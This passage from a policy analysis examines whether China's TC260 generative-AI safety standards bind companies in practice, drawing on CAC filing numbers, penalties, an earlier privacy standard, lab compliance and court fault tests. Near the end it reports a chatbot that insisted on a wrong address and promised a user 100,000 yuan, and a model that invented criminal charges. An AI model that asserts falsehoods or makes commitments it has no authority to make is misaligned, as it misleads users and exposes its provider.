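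If regulators use the Framework to judge companies, the case for calling it guidance is weaker, even though ignoring it carries no penalty of its own. A company that had done much less than TC260 recommends would need a good explanation. Any penalty would be for breaking a binding rule, such as the Interim Measures, but the Framework would have influenced the decision.

Wen's claim is weaker than the claim that filing makes TC260's standards compulsory, because a company that departs from the Framework can still launch its service and defend its own method later. Wen also said only that regulators *can* use the Framework in this way, and gave no example of one doing so. The point about consumer trust even supports the case for guidance, since companies can gain a reputation for voluntary compliance only if they are free not to comply.

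Because so many of the Framework's measures are general, an official who used it to assess a company would have to rely more on their own judgement, and a cautious company might do more than the Framework recommends. Wen's argument also applies to companies that the filing argument does not cover. A bank that uses a model only among its own staff has no generative AI service to file, but it still has duties under the Cybersecurity Law, and a regulator could consult TC260's texts when judging whether the bank had met them.

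## What enforcement and company practice show

No published penalty clearly shows a regulator using a TC260 text to judge whether an AI company complied with the law. When regulators explain the legal basis for a penalty, they cite laws and binding rules.

### Penalties and their legal basis

In December 2025, Chongqing's internet regulator announced penalties against an AI platform in the city's Rongchang district. According to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025), the operator had not set up the required cybersecurity and content-moderation systems, and its chat function produced prohibited material as a result. Regulators cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures, issued a formal warning and set a deadline for fixing the problems.

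In April 2026, the CAC found that three much larger products, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, all from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, had failed to label AI-generated content properly. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the CAC cited several laws and rules, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and its own labelling rules. TechNode does not name GB 45438-2025, the mandatory labelling standard, though its list may be incomplete. The CAC would not have needed the standard to penalise an app with no label at all, because the labelling rules already require one.

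Some cases concern the filing itself. The CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2025, and its early targets included products whose providers had skipped filing or registration. An inspector can tell that a product has no filing number without testing its answers, so these cases provide little evidence about the standard. By the end of the year, the CAC was also acting against people who used AI for impersonation, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), but those cases mostly concern how people use a model.

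Chinese agencies can penalise a company only for breaking a law, regulation or rule, so a recommended standard would not be the legal basis of a penalty even if the inspector had checked every clause. The absence of TC260 texts from penalty notices is therefore weak evidence that inspectors don't use them. In Rongchang, the inspectors could have compared the platform's safeguards with the *Basic Requirements*, but a chatbot without a working moderation system would probably fail under any reading of the law.

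No regulator appears to have published a decision penalising a provider because its working filter had too few blocked keywords, such as 7,000 instead of 10,000. Such a decision would be more informative because the figure of 10,000 would clearly have come from TC260, even though the legal basis would still be the Interim Measures.

### Filings accepted and refused

If the standard works mainly as a condition of filing, most of its effect comes before any penalty. The best evidence would be the reasons officials give for refusing an application, but the CAC announces only the services that pass.

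The Cyberspace Administration of China had 302 generative AI services on file at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, 2024). The number rose to 346 by the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (Xinhua, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025), and to 439 by 30 June (MLex, *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator*, 2025). By 1 November the total was 611, with another 306 products under the lighter registration procedure (GMT8 Press, *State Internet Information Office*, 2025).

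Another 48 services completed filing in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). If the CAC removed none, the total was at least 659 by the end of February, and probably higher because this sum leaves out any services filed in November and December 2025.

The total doubled in the ten months to November 2025, so hundreds of providers can evidently satisfy the reviewers, but they may not all have met the standard. The published totals are consistent with reviewers applying every threshold strictly and returning weak applications until they pass, but also with reviewers accepting assessments that find a service only partly meets the requirements.

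The earliest filings show that the procedure can work without a final TC260 text. Digital Policy Alert counts 238 of the 302 services as new in 2024, which leaves 64 from 2023, before TC260-003 came out. Some of those applicants may have used the draft, which was available from October 2023.

No official count of refusals appears to be public, so people outside the CAC cannot tell how often applicants fail, or whether they fail for missing the 90 percent pass rate or for an unrelated reason. The view that the standard is a condition of filing therefore still depends on the practitioners' handbook and the overlap between TC260's texts and the documents that provincial offices request.

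### An earlier voluntary standard on personal information

Regulators have previously used a voluntary TC260 standard to judge companies. GB/T 35273, the committee's *Personal Information Security Specification*, was published in December 2017 and took effect in May 2018. The Cybersecurity Law already required companies to obtain consent and collect only necessary information, but it gave few details. The specification explained what proper consent looked like.

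The CAC used the specification almost at once. In January 2018, it summoned managers of the payment app Alipay and its credit-scoring affiliate, Sesame Credit, because a pre-ticked box in Alipay's annual spending summary had signed users up to a Sesame Credit agreement. The CAC said this went against the spirit of the specification, even though the specification was a recommended standard and would not take effect for almost four months.

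A much larger test followed in 2019, when the CAC and three other agencies ran a year-long campaign against apps that collected personal information illegally. They asked TC260 and three industry and consumer bodies to organise assessments of popular apps, using the law and relevant national standards, so the committee responsible for the voluntary specification helped decide which apps had a problem. Late in the year, the four agencies issued their own list of practices that count as illegal collection. Inspectors then had an official text to cite and depended less on the standard.

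This history supports Wen's idea of a measuring stick. Companies had good reason to follow GB/T 35273 even though they could not be fined for breaching the standard itself. The history also suggests that regulators wanted their own text once they were judging large numbers of apps.

The experience with apps is only a partial guide to generative AI. Apps did not need a filing of this kind before launch, so the agencies had to put pressure on companies afterwards, often by naming them publicly. The CAC can make demands of an AI provider privately while the provider waits for a filing number. A TC260 document on AI could therefore have more influence than GB/T 35273 had but leave less public evidence of it.

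AI models are also harder to check than apps in some ways. An inspector with a phone can read an app's privacy policy and see which permissions it requests, but questioning a chatbot does not reliably show where its training data came from or whether the company was allowed to use it.

### Compliance after filing

CSET says in the preface to its translation of GB/T 45654-2025 that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese AI industry. The preface mentions the standard's procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET (2025) raises a similar doubt in a December overview of China's generative AI standards. Both remarks are judgements about companies' incentives, and CSET gives no compliance data.

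The doubt is more convincing for training data than for a model's answers. People doing both the manual check and the refusal tests in Appendix B would need about 27 hours to review the minimum of 1,600 results at one minute each. A lab that releases a new model every month could manage that. Tracing the rights to the copyrighted works in a large training set would take far longer, and a reviewer who tests the finished chatbot is unlikely to notice if the lab skipped it.

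A filing records a model at one point in time, but with fast releases the provider may change the model many times afterwards. TC260-003 tells providers to repeat the safety assessment after important updates. There appears to be no public record of how often they do so or how often the CAC checks.

CSET also complains that the full texts of new standards often appear months late. China finalised the *Basic Requirements* in April 2025 and published the text two months later. It also finalised the standards on data annotation and training data that April. Both took effect on 1 November, but CSET had still not found a public copy of either by 19 December.

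Companies could consult the drafts, public since April 2024. Those that took part in the drafting knew more, but others could not be sure which clauses had changed. It is hard to treat a standard as mandatory in practice while many of the companies it covers cannot read the final version. This problem affects the two supporting standards much more than the *Basic Requirements*, whose text was available for months before it took effect.

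Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) give a different impression of company behaviour in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, published by the Asia Society, an American non-profit. The report describes what they heard around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin found that China's leading labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. Graylin writes that developers follow the government's rules and already consider them burdensome.

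These are impressions from conversations, not survey or audit results, and a lab has a reason to tell a visitor that it obeys the law. The complaint about the burden is more credible, since companies seldom complain about rules they can ignore. But Graylin is describing government rules in general, so the burden could come from the Interim Measures, the filing procedure or the labelling rules as much as from any TC260 threshold.

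CSET and Graylin may both be right. A lab that sees safety as compliance will put its effort into whatever officials check. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. If so, labs would be very careful with political content, which the provincial and central offices test themselves, and less careful with copyright permissions, which are hard to verify. They would also have little reason to work on risks TC260 has set no test for.

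American restrictions on computing power may also limit how much the labs test. Several people told Graylin that the restrictions leave labs with fewer resources for safety evaluation and make them more likely to cut corners. These people were arguing against the restrictions, so the claim serves their interests, but it is consistent with CSET's concern about competition.

Independent evaluators could reduce the uncertainty, but they have limited powers. In the same report, Paul Triolo describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator of advanced models, but he found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other companies' models before release or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops models that compete with the ones it might evaluate.

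Outside researchers can test any model with public weights on the standard's 31 risks. A poor result would be informative but would not prove that the provider had broken a condition of its filing, because the downloadable model may differ from the version the CAC reviewed, and the public service has filters around it. To check compliance properly, researchers would need the filed version, the provider's test questions and its data records.

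### How courts judge fault

Courts could give TC260's texts force without any filing. A person harmed by an AI service can sue the provider, and the judge may then have to decide whether the provider took enough care.

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued its first policy document on AI disputes, the *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*. The document carries considerable practical authority because it guides courts across the country in applying existing statutes. It creates no new law, and Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that it is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation.

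Under Article 3, the person suing generally has to show that the defendant was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider how and where the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how widely it could cause harm. They should also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

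The article does not mention national standards, but a court could consider them under its wording on preventive measures and technical possibility. A claimant could use the *Basic Requirements* to show that keyword filters and regular testing were feasible and normal in the industry. A provider could submit its assessment report to show that it had taken precautions. Either way, the standard would be evidence about fault, and the judge could still depart from it, which is consistent with Chen's argument.

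A provider can be liable even if its service tests well. Under Article 7, a provider is liable if its service generates content that damages someone's reputation or privacy and the provider does not act promptly after that person notifies it. Suppose a chatbot passes its output check with 950 acceptable answers out of 1,000, then falsely tells users that a named teacher has a fraud conviction. The teacher sends proof of identity and preliminary evidence, but the provider does nothing for weeks. The 95 percent pass rate would do little to help the provider, because the teacher's claim concerns its failure to respond.

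Records kept for the standard could matter more in copyright cases. According to Zhao, a developer that denies infringement may have to produce evidence of its training-data sources, its training records and how its model works. A company that has documented its data sources for a safety assessment will already have some of this evidence. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), an article in the court newspaper People's Court Daily, adds that judges should weigh safety compliance measures and disclosure when deciding the liability of open-source software providers. Those measures could include following a recommended standard, though the article does not name one.

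Physical AI products, such as self-driving cars, fall under product liability instead, according to Sun (2026) in *规则转译*, a commentary on the court's document. The central issue is whether the product was defective, and judges consider its purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user had. National standards carry more weight here, because the Product Quality Law has long treated failure to meet a national or industry standard on health and safety as a defect. But Sun distinguishes such products from generative AI, which mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure people. The *Basic Requirements* cover generative AI.

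Judgments against AI providers are still few. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. The chatbot insisted that it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was not. The user sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed (Liang, 2026). Liang describes the court's approach as a fault test aligned with the Interim Measures.

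Another court found a provider liable after its model invented criminal charges, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). No known judgment against an AI provider appears to rely on a TC260 text, but there are too few cases to infer much about how judges will treat the *Basic Requirements* when a claimant cites them.

A single judgment that measured a provider's precautions against a TC260 standard could have a wide effect if it entered the national case database, because lawyers elsewhere would have a model to follow. Article 22 of the court's document calls for greater use of the database to make rulings more consistent, and the drafters plan to guide lower courts on unsettled questions through reference cases and official answers.
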